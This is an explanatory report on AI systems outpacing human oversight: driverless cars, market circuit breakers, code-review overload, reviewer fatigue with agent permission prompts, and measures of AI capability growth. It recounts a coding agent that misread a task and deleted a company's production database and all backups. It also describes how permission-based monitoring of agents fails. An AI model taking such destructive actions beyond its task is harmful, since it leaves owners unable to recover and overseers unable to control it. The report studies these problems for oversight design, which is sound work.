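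Requiring human approval also works only when it is safe to wait, which is often not the case for a car in traffic. Waymo's driverless taxis sometimes ask a human for confirmation before they cross a junction where the traffic lights have failed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they passed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the traffic jams.

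Supervision works only if people can react in the time available, which is impossible in a crash that lasts less than half a second. Even when there is enough time, people find it hard to keep watching a machine that rarely fails. In cars that steer themselves but need an attentive driver, the monotony tires people and many trust the system too much, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). (The IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund.)

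Limits set in advance can keep up with a machine because another machine enforces them. The best-known examples are financial markets' circuit breakers. Under the US rules that JD Supra summarised in 2020, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 before 3:25 p.m. stops share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. According to the law firm Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), futures exchanges generally stop trading in broad index futures when all share trading halts, so sellers cannot switch to futures. For the hours when US markets are closed, CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a two-minute pause in S&P 500 futures after a move of more than 3.5% within an hour, and a hard limit of 7% in either direction.

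A 15-minute halt gives people time to find out what is happening, unlike the five-second pause of 2010. But these limits deal only with dangers that somebody foresaw. A share can fall by 1% in half a second without coming near any of the market-wide thresholds. Knight also had limits, including a cap on the price of an order, but the cap did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, such as the 212 that caused the trouble. Before the 2010 rule took effect, Knight reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied it. The firm mostly checked that the existing controls worked and did not consider what would happen if the router itself went wrong.

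### Stopping and undoing what an AI agent does

The European Union's AI Act requires that human overseers be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system with a stop button or similar mechanism, but an AI agent does not necessarily count as high-risk. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that the Act's approach to oversight suits systems designed to work largely without people. They also argue that regulators who check an agent only occasionally lack suitable tools to oversee it and intervene when necessary.

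Even a working stop button cannot undo harm that has already happened, and somebody has to decide to press it. Stopping a system halfway through a task can also cause new problems. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo told its whole fleet to pull over and park, according to a company statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive. But by then some stationary robotaxis were blocking others, and a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. A command that treats every car separately cannot easily do this.

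Rolling back, or restoring the state before the mistake, works best when everything the agent changed is in one place and a copy survives. Knight could not undo its trades by restoring a server, because each trade involved another party. A rollback can also fail when the agent can reach the copy. In April 2026, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted thirty hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

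Somebody who noticed the deletion after one second would have had eight seconds left to understand it and stop the agent, so better supervision would have done little to help PocketOS. The company could have recovered much more of its data from a backup that the agent had no permission to delete, even though the deletion would have been just as fast.

### Why driverless cars are a hard case for the worry

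Letting machines decide faster than people can intervene is not always dangerous, as the record of driverless cars suggests. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 14 metres in the second that a person needs to notice something and react, so a remote supervisor could not prevent most collisions. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars, against 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets, a reduction of 82%. Waymo's figure covers 271 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026.

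Waymo has an interest in the result, and its comparison raises the human figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about three-quarters. IIHS researchers, working independently with data from 2021 to 2024, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. Their sample included only 64 driverless Waymo crashes serious enough that a person would probably have reported them, but their finding gives Waymo's some support.

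Part of the explanation is that the formula gives the harm from a fault once it has begun, but the total risk also depends on how often faults begin. A driver that reacts quickly makes fewer of them. Waymo's software replaces the driver who reacts too late in Wiener's example, so its quick reactions help prevent such crashes.

A car also has less opportunity to repeat a mistake. It can hit only what is in its way, and a collision normally stops it, whereas Knight's router could make the same error 1,480 times in a second. Most people also agree on what a crash is, and over millions of miles there are enough of them to count. People can therefore oversee the cars through their record, and withdraw them if it gets worse, without reviewing every driving decision. An agent that manages a company's files may make just as few mistakes, but one of them could destroy all the files, and the owner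 may have no comparable record from which to judge the risk.

Oversight that relies on average performance is weakest in unusual conditions. In May 2026 Waymo suspended service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars that could fail to recognise closed ramps and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. By then its cars had entered closed work zones on freeways more than a dozen times. Waymo took them off the freeways, changed the software and later resumed the service.

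On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of a freeway south of San Francisco. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and that an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended its freeway rides elsewhere the same day.

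These incidents are consistent with the 82%. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries in the construction zones, and its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. The incidents do show a weakness that the average hides, which makes a fleet more like Knight's servers than a crowd of human drivers. Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, but Waymo's cars share software, so three of them could make the same mistake in the same place.

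The regulator took six days from the first November incident to the ban, far longer than a trading program takes to act. The delay mattered little because the incursions were rare and had so far been harmless. Finding out whether a repair had worked took much longer. The regulator had already seen similar incidents on 18 May, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, and almost six months passed before the November incidents showed that Waymo's corrections were not enough. Under the ban, Waymo must show that its next correction works before its driverless cars return to California freeways, so the regulator can take as long as it needs to judge the evidence.

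## Action volume and review capacity

People can fall behind the systems they oversee even when no single decision is urgent, because there may be too many decisions to review. California's regulator can take months over Waymo's next correction partly because it has only one to judge. If fifty companies each submitted one every week, none would be urgent, but the regulator might never get through them all.

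### Why queues grow before capacity runs out

Waits for review grow long even before work arrives faster than reviewers can handle it, because work arrives irregularly and a reviewer cannot save an idle half-hour in the morning for a busy afternoon.

In the simplest queue, λ outputs an hour arrive at random and one reviewer can check μ an hour on average. The average time from an output's arrival to the end of its review is then

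W = 1/(μ − λ) hours

Suppose μ is 10, so that a review takes six minutes on average.

| Arrivals per hour | Reviewer's time in use | Average time in the system | Average number in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | half an hour | 4 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 19 |
| 12 | all of it | no steady value | grows by 16 in an eight-hour day |

Going from 8 to 9.5 arrivals adds less than a fifth to the work but quadruples the time.

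The formula assumes that outputs arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate, that review times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution, and that the reviewer takes the outputs in order and never skips one. It gives a long-run average, which can take time to reach. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, a reviewer who starts with no backlog may need weeks to build up the typical queue, so a team close to its limit can seem to be keeping up at first. If every review took exactly six minutes, the average times would drop to 18 minutes and a little over an hour. If the outputs also arrived at perfectly even intervals, none would wait as long as fewer than ten arrived an hour. At 12 an hour, the backlog grows however regular the arrivals and reviews are.

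A short overload can leave a backlog that takes much longer to clear. If a reviewer can check 10 outputs an hour and 12 arrive, 80 are waiting after a 40-hour week. If arrivals then fall to 9.5 an hour, the backlog shrinks by only one output every two hours and lasts another four weeks.

The least realistic assumption is that every output gets the same careful check however long the queue is. Reviewers under pressure read faster, approve outputs without checking them, or pass them to a machine. This keeps the queue short despite the overload, but leaves work that nobody has examined properly.

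### A company that doubled its output

Software is the best place to look for AI output outpacing review, because AI has raised output there so quickly. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counted 16.46 million public commits (saved sets of changes to code) credited to AI tools in September 2026. That is more than six a second and 19.8 times the count a year earlier. The count includes only commits that name an AI tool, so better labelling may explain part of the rise.

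Anthropic's figures showed its engineers shipping about eight times as much code as before, but did not include how much review capacity had grown. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured both at another, unnamed company, which sells customer-support software and pays for AI coding tools without usage limits. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set the goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to the shared code, and merging it applies the change.

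The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, April 2026, when active developers submitted an average of 44.3 changes each, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its changes as written by AI.

Developers chose when to start using the AI tools and how heavily to use them, and early adopters had been far more productive than their colleagues even before they adopted. He et al. therefore compared each developer with their own earlier output, and used colleagues whose AI use had not changed to filter out company-wide trends. Their estimates of the average rise in output after adoption range from about 14% to 42% depending on the method, and the two lowest are not statistically significant by the usual standard. This uncertainty matters less for oversight than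 for claims about productivity, because reviewers had to deal with the extra changes whatever had caused them.

The number of changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that people approved without commenting stayed at around half.

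For every 100 changes the company had before the growth, it later had roughly 310. The number that people reviewed more than doubled, from 89 to about 211, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, not much faster than the number of reviewers grew. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Each person's capacity for considered comment seems to have been nearly fixed, and most of the additional reviews were silent approvals. Some of these may have followed a careful reading that found no problems, but the records don't distinguish them from approvals given without one.

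The timing suggests that the company was overloaded before it moved review to machines, and didn't move it simply because it trusted them. As volume rose during 2025, the slowest tenth of changes took longer, eventually needing at least 66 hours from first commit to completion. This figure fell again in 2026. For changes that received a written human comment, however, it rose from 63 hours before the growth to a peak of about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure recovered because fewer changes received human comments.

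Changes written by AI also took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. If they took longer because they were harder to read, each review was taking more time while the number of reviews was rising. But the changes the company labeled as AI-written may have been more complicated for other reasons.

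Code written by people also goes unreviewed, however. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 changes by AI agents in public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that 61% had received no review. In the projects for which they had changes by both agents and people, 29% of agents' changes and 35% of people's had received none. At least one person had reviewed about 30% of these changes by agents and 31% of those by people. The 61% therefore reflects the sort of project in which agents work more than how people treat agents' code. About a quarter of human reviewers' comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2% of their comments on people's changes.

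### What an unchanged revert rate can show

The company's thinner review does not seem to have let much more bad code through. The share of changes that reverted an earlier one declined slightly, and the share of a developer's changes that were reverts did not rise with AI adoption. He and colleagues also found that within a week of merging an AI-written change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than after other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so AI users seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs.

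A revert needs more than a fault. Somebody has to notice the fault, trace it to a particular change and decide that undoing the change is better than repairing it:

reverts = faults merged × share that people notice and undo

If 1,000 merged changes contain 40 faults and people revert half of them, there are 20 reverts. If thinner review lets 80 faults through and busier staff revert only a quarter, there are still 20. The share of faults reverted could also fall for a harmless reason, because AI has made repairs easier to write and a repair does not count as a revert.

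The company's bug fixes give some reason for caution. At April 2026 usage levels, the model implies 2.6 times as many bug fixes per developer as without AI, but only 1.8 times as many changes overall. The researchers could not tell whether developers were using AI to clear old bugs or fixing new ones that agents had introduced. They also sorted the changes partly by title, which may have affected the count because AI tools write titles in a more regular form than people do.

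The steady revert rate is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weak evidence that review remained effective, because the written comments, the slower queue and the unreviewed changes all suggest that it weakened. Review could have weakened without a collapse in quality if the lost human reviews had rarely caught serious faults, or if the automated reviews caught enough of them. To decide between these explanations, the company would need records of outages, security holes and the cost of later maintenance, which the study lacks.

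### From code written to software released

When work must pass human review, overloaded reviewers delay it, as in Amodei's example of the drug candidates. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a person types, interactive agents edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work on a task independently and return a finished change. The economists matched each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier. The adopters chose the tools themselves, as did the developers at the company He and colleagues studied, but adopters and their matches had followed similar trends before adoption.

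Press reports cite different figures from the paper. MIT Sloan reports that coding activity rose 180% and software releases 30%. These figures are the cumulative effect of all three generations of tools, with activity measured in commits. Quartz (2026) reports rises of 741% and 20%, but it measures activity in lines of code and covers only interactive agents. Quartz attributes its figures to the latest tools, although autonomous agents are the later generation. Lines of code also make the gap between activity and releases look larger than commits do, because an agent can write a very long file for a modest change.

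Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with fresh human effort. If AI multiplies what arrives from the previous stage by A while human effort stays fixed, the stage's own output grows by the factor

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly the stage depends on the work it receives, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of that work can replace human effort. The estimate for σ is 0.25, which means that replacement is very difficult and makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is one half, for illustration, twice as much code raises the next stage's output by 21%, ten times as much raises it by 26%, and an unlimited supply would add almost nothing further.

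This human effort includes review, coordination and design decisions, which the model does not separate. The results by stage set a rough limit on how much of the gap between growth in code and growth in releases review by colleagues can explain. With all three generations of tools, lines of code grew 17.3-fold, files 3.9-fold, commits 2.8-fold, pull requests 2.5-fold, projects 1.5-fold and releases 1.3-fold. Lines of code therefore outgrew releases by a factor of about 13. Of this, a factor of 4.4 arises between lines and files, before a colleague sees the code. Only a factor of about 1.9 arises after a developer opens a pull request, and it also includes decisions about which projects to start and when to release.

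Developers check their agents' code before they open a pull request, so checking of all kinds may account for more than pull request review alone. Other causes are unrelated to checking. The data record whether a developer made a release but not how much was in it, so a team that packs twice as many features into its monthly release appears to have gained nothing. Users also have limited time to try new apps, which better review cannot change. Across four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no rise in their total use during the first three months.

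### What overload does to reviewers

Review capacity depends on the quality of checks as well as the hours available, and quality depends partly on how many checks the reviewer has already done. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two safety systems for the same coding agent, one of which refers five actions a day to a person and the other five hundred. The paper argues that the second system, which most people would call safer, can be less safe because routine requests use up the attention the reviewer needs for the dangerous one.

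The largest measurement of how well people review an agent's actions comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of the prompts in which it asks for permission to act. This figure alone doesn't show that they review carelessly, because if one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The company therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked with the agent, and at some point it replaced one harmless prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

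These numbers illustrate the argument for asking less often. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, five of them dangerous. A reviewer who sees all 500, and catches 17% of the dangerous ones among the first 50 and 5% after that, will stop about 0.3 dangerous actions a day on average. If a filter passes on only the 20 most suspicious actions, and these include four of the dangerous ones, the same reviewer will stop about 0.7. This advantage depends on how well the filter selects, because if it picked actions at random, most of the dangerous ones would go ahead unseen.

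Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing most prompts with an AI checker, which blocked far more of the dangerous commands. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, so they may have cared less than an owner would, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Tiredness cannot be the whole explanation, since even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

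*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions, so even a careful reader learns very little from the prompt. Because the study examined only reports of failures, it cannot show how often review works.

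*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. It found that 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. That second share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. It was higher among developers who had heard of security or privacy incidents with agents (70%) than among those who had not (43%), even after accounting for how much each person used agents. Knowing about the danger apparently does not make up for a lack of time. The answers are self-reported and the sample is not representative, but respondents had little reason to make themselves look careless.

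Repeated approval can easily be mistaken for confidence in the agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when they were short of time. If a company treats a long record of approvals as proof that an agent deserves more freedom, it may therefore be relying on a record that reflects its staff's fatigue. Refusing a request can also add to reviewers' work, because agents are designed to look for another way to reach the goal and may then ask again.

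Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Unlike fatigue, it can affect a rested person with a single output to check. The evidence from code review is mixed. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human ones. This fits the extra comments that AI-written changes drew at He and colleagues' company. People do not seem to defer to AI code as a rule. But initial distrust does not help when nobody opens the change, and the respondents reported a similar range of checks for both kinds of code.

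The shortcuts people use to save time can be a subtler form of deference. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' employer. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. Tests make checking much quicker, but they cover only the faults that somebody thought of, and the agent may have written the tests itself.

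Over time, overload and delegation may reduce the skill that review requires. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a version of this the irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the idea to AI agents and argue that overseeing them wears down the abilities that oversight needs. For example, a developer who writes little code may take longer to check each change, or miss more in the same time, which would reduce review capacity even if the number of reviewers stayed the same.

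Much of the evidence in this position paper comes from other kinds of work, such as essay writing. Scientific American reports research suggesting that junior developers who rely heavily on AI may have more trouble understanding the code they generated. This is a particular concern for review because junior developers would normally go on to become reviewers. But nobody has yet followed a group of reviewers long enough to measure how much this loss of understanding would reduce review capacity.

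Agents that work with one another add to the review load because their interactions also need watching. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Most pairs may never exchange a message, so these counts are upper limits, but hiring reviewers in proportion to the number of agents may still not be enough. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, includes "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines.

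### Mathematics papers and a conference

Academic publishing has the same problem of matching review capacity to submissions, but less power to adjust. A company employs both the people who submit changes and the people who review them, so it can slow submissions to protect its reviewers. Most referees of an academic paper are volunteers who work elsewhere, so the author bears little of the burden of reviewing it. Open-source software has a similar problem. According to Scientific American, some projects have reported a rise in poor AI-driven submissions that take up their core developers' time.

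On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. A small team can write instructions on that scale quickly, but it cannot read the results as quickly.

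According to the Xena Project (2026), which promotes computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. For these, referees mainly need to judge whether the theorem matters. If one referee spent a full week on each of the nearly 400 others, the work would take about eight working years.

Three of the 722 papers were withdrawn, a rate of 0.4%, but this figure has the same weakness as the company's revert rate. It counts only the errors found within a day, when nobody could have read most of the papers, so the number that remain is unknown. The consequences are milder than in software, because merged code runs whether or not anyone has read it, while a mathematics paper can sit unread for years without harm as long as nobody builds on it. A backlog of papers mainly causes delay, with the risk that good papers by less famous authors wait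 behind many others.

A conference must review all its papers between a single submission deadline and a fixed programme date. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, drew about 800 submissions to each of its two previous editions. In November 2026, its public list for 2027 showed 1,665. If each paper needs three reviews and one person can properly write ten, the conference needs about 500 reviewers, up from 240. It would have to find the additional 260 within months, although experts in the field take many years to train.

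In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Its experimental rules limit each author to five submissions, which appear publicly under the author's name. Each paper also needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

The cap stops one person with a capable model from submitting fifty papers, but it does not limit how many people submit five, and the list reached 1,665 under the new rules. The video may do more, because it takes a person some time for every paper and lets reviewers quickly find authors who do not understand their own result. An author could still read out an AI-written explanation, and someone on the committee would have to watch closely enough to notice.

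## How fast AI capability is growing, and how that is measured

Arguments about reaction time and review capacity can start from agreed numbers because seconds and submissions are easy to count. Comparing AI progress with institutional adaptation requires a growth rate for capability, which nobody can count directly. Researchers estimate that rate from models' test results, and the estimate depends partly on how they convert those results into a number.

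### What a growth rate needs

Ranking models requires only a scale that puts them in order. Telling whether progress is speeding up requires comparing differences, so one unit must mean the same amount everywhere on the scale. A scale with this property, such as degrees Celsius, is called an interval scale. Calculating a doubling time also requires ratios, which are meaningful only if the scale has a true zero. The Kelvin scale has one, so 200 kelvins is twice as hot as 100. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, because zero on that scale is only the freezing point of water.

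*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale, on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability, let alone a ratio scale. A pupil who answers six questions out of ten correctly scores 50% higher than one who answers four, but is not 50% better at maths. A score of zero rarely means complete inability, and 100% rarely means mastery. Scores do usually rank models in the right order.

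Suppose a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of human work, doubles every six months. The table shows this progress on three scales. The last column is the score on a test of only eight-hour tasks, assuming that the odds of success double whenever the time horizon does.

| Time | Length of task | Doublings so far | Score on eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
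| Start | 1 hour | 0 | 11% |
| 6 months | 2 hours | 1 | 20% |
| 1 year | 4 hours | 2 | 33% |
| 18 months | 8 hours | 3 | 50% |
| 2 years | 16 hours | 4 | 67% |
| 30 months | 32 hours | 5 | 80% |
| 3 years | 64 hours | 6 | 89% |

Growth is exponential when measured in hours and linear when measured in doublings, while the test score rises faster at first and then more slowly. The last six months add 32 hours, which is one doubling, or nine points on the test. Someone who followed only the test score would report that progress was slowing.

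Changing the scale used to measure capability can change the shape of the growth curve, but not the date on which a model passes a fixed threshold, because rescaling keeps scores in the same order. A rule based on the assumption that no tool can do a week's work unaided becomes outdated when a tool first does so, whatever the shape of the curve. Forecasts of when models will pass such thresholds can therefore be useful to lawmakers even if no one can settle whether capability "really" grows exponentially.

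### METR's time horizon

The most widely cited growth rate comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring models' ability in units of human working time, which has a true zero and meaningful ratios.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers first collect self-contained tasks that a computer can grade, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They pay skilled professionals to complete the tasks as quickly as possible, and take the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. (The geometric mean of two hours and eight hours is four, so one very slow person distorts it less than an ordinary average.) An AI agent then attempts each task six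 times. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half whatever β is, so h is the 50% time horizon. With β = 1, as in the table above, an agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

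The hours in a model's time horizon measure the difficulty of the tasks it can complete. A model with a two-hour horizon may take twenty minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours, and METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in an hour. A long task in METR's sense is one that can't easily be divided among people, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new fault. The time horizon therefore doesn't measure how fast a model acts or how much work its supervisor will have to review.

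A model's performance is also more uneven than a single number suggests. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon shrinks sharply when more reliability is required. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which tabulates METR's data, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only 70 minutes. The 80% horizon is more relevant to a manager deciding which work needs no review, though for many jobs even one failure in five would be too many.

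### From seven months to about four

In March 2025 METR estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR revised its tests, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It then estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days.

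These two figures cover different periods, so they don't show that the pace nearly doubled within a year. Over the whole period from 2019, the revised estimate was still 196 days. The choice of tasks also affected the estimate. For the years since 2023, the old tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days. The new tasks lowered the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper although none of the models had changed. Starting in 2024 instead gave a doubling time of 89 days.

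METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, after which its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 became 129 days (interval 104 to 158), according to Metavert, which consulted the data file in October 2026. That is roughly sevenfold growth a year, with a range of fivefold to elevenfold. The seven-month figure would give less than fourfold.

Lewis objects to reading such figures as growth in capability. Opus 4.6 came out about three months after Opus 4.5, and its horizon was more than twice as long. If hours measured capability, that one update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis suspects that the horizon grows exponentially because people need exponentially more time as tasks become harder for them. The share of METR's tasks that the best models complete has risen much more steadily, by around six percentage points for each doubling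 of the horizon. The doubling time still describes the horizon's growth well, and it can be used to estimate when models may complete tasks that take people a week or a month. But it does not imply that models become seven times as useful, or as dangerous, each year.

METR published a new round of measurements on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes tests on much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the fast doubling times apply mainly to work that a computer can check. The models were weaker where a task required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical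 arguments. Developers can train a model by rewarding it for correct answers, which works well for code and mathematics but is much harder for a question such as which line of research to pursue.

### Test tasks and real work

OpenAI has measured its agents on the work its own researchers do. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Results also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

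These levels are far below METR's, which had already credited a February model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from similar data that extrapolating the METR chart greatly overestimates what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. But the hours are not quite comparable, because METR's contractors start each task without background knowledge, and METR thinks their times probably overestimate what an expert would need. Someone who knows the codebase might finish one of METR's 12-hour tasks in an afternoon.

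METR's and OpenAI's figures agree more closely on growth rates than on levels. Fitting a curve like METR's to OpenAI's figures, with each band of tasks assigned its middle length (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling about every five months. But the October curve is also flatter, so the 80% horizon grew much more slowly, as Naam found. Each month's curve rests on only two data points, so these estimates are rough. Still, the two findings are compatible, because agents may quickly become able to do longer tasks some of the time without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

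### The capability index and the question of acceleration

METR needs human times for its tasks, and most tests of AI come without any. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many such tests, called benchmarks, into one score. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that converts any number into a percentage. With α = 1, a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and one that is a unit below scores 27%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. Two models that have never taken the same test can then be placed on one scale, as long as other models link their tests.

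The index's units are arbitrary. Lewis notes that Epoch first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and later rescaled the index so that it scored 150, so it makes no sense to call a model that scores 150 15% better than one that scores 130. Equal differences in score do have a meaning within the index's statistical model, but only because the formula assumes the same S-shaped curve for every benchmark.

METR's curve has the same form if C is the logarithm of the time horizon and D is the logarithm of the task's length. Each doubling of the horizon adds a fixed amount to its logarithm, so the horizon grows exponentially when its logarithm grows steadily. This is why the index tends to look like a gently rising line while the chart of time horizons curves steeply upwards.

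Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined whether the pace had changed since 2023. Its researchers used four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined score from several mathematics benchmarks, and a score from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. They fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked which best predicted the later part. Because the time horizon is measured on a logarithmic scale, acceleration on that measure means its doubling time shortened.

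Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress among reasoning models was two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the analysis cannot determine the current rate or whether it will keep rising.

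WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. On this benchmark, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. Epoch also had only a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change. The three measures that did show acceleration mainly test programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so Epoch warns that the acceleration may not extend to other work.

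Lewis suggests that the faster rise in scores may come from changes in the benchmarks. Many new benchmarks appeared at about the same time as reasoning models, and they favoured the multi-step problems at which those models excel. If the newer tests also separate models more sharply, scores would rise faster even if progress were steady. METR's collection combines short, simple tasks with longer ones from another source, so its results may show a similar artificial speed-up. If so, its agreement with Epoch's index is weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems. The flat result on WeirdML fits Lewis's explanation as well as it fits Epoch's. A set of tests unchanged since 2023, with many tasks outside mathematics and code, would help to decide between them.

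### METR's study of Anthropic

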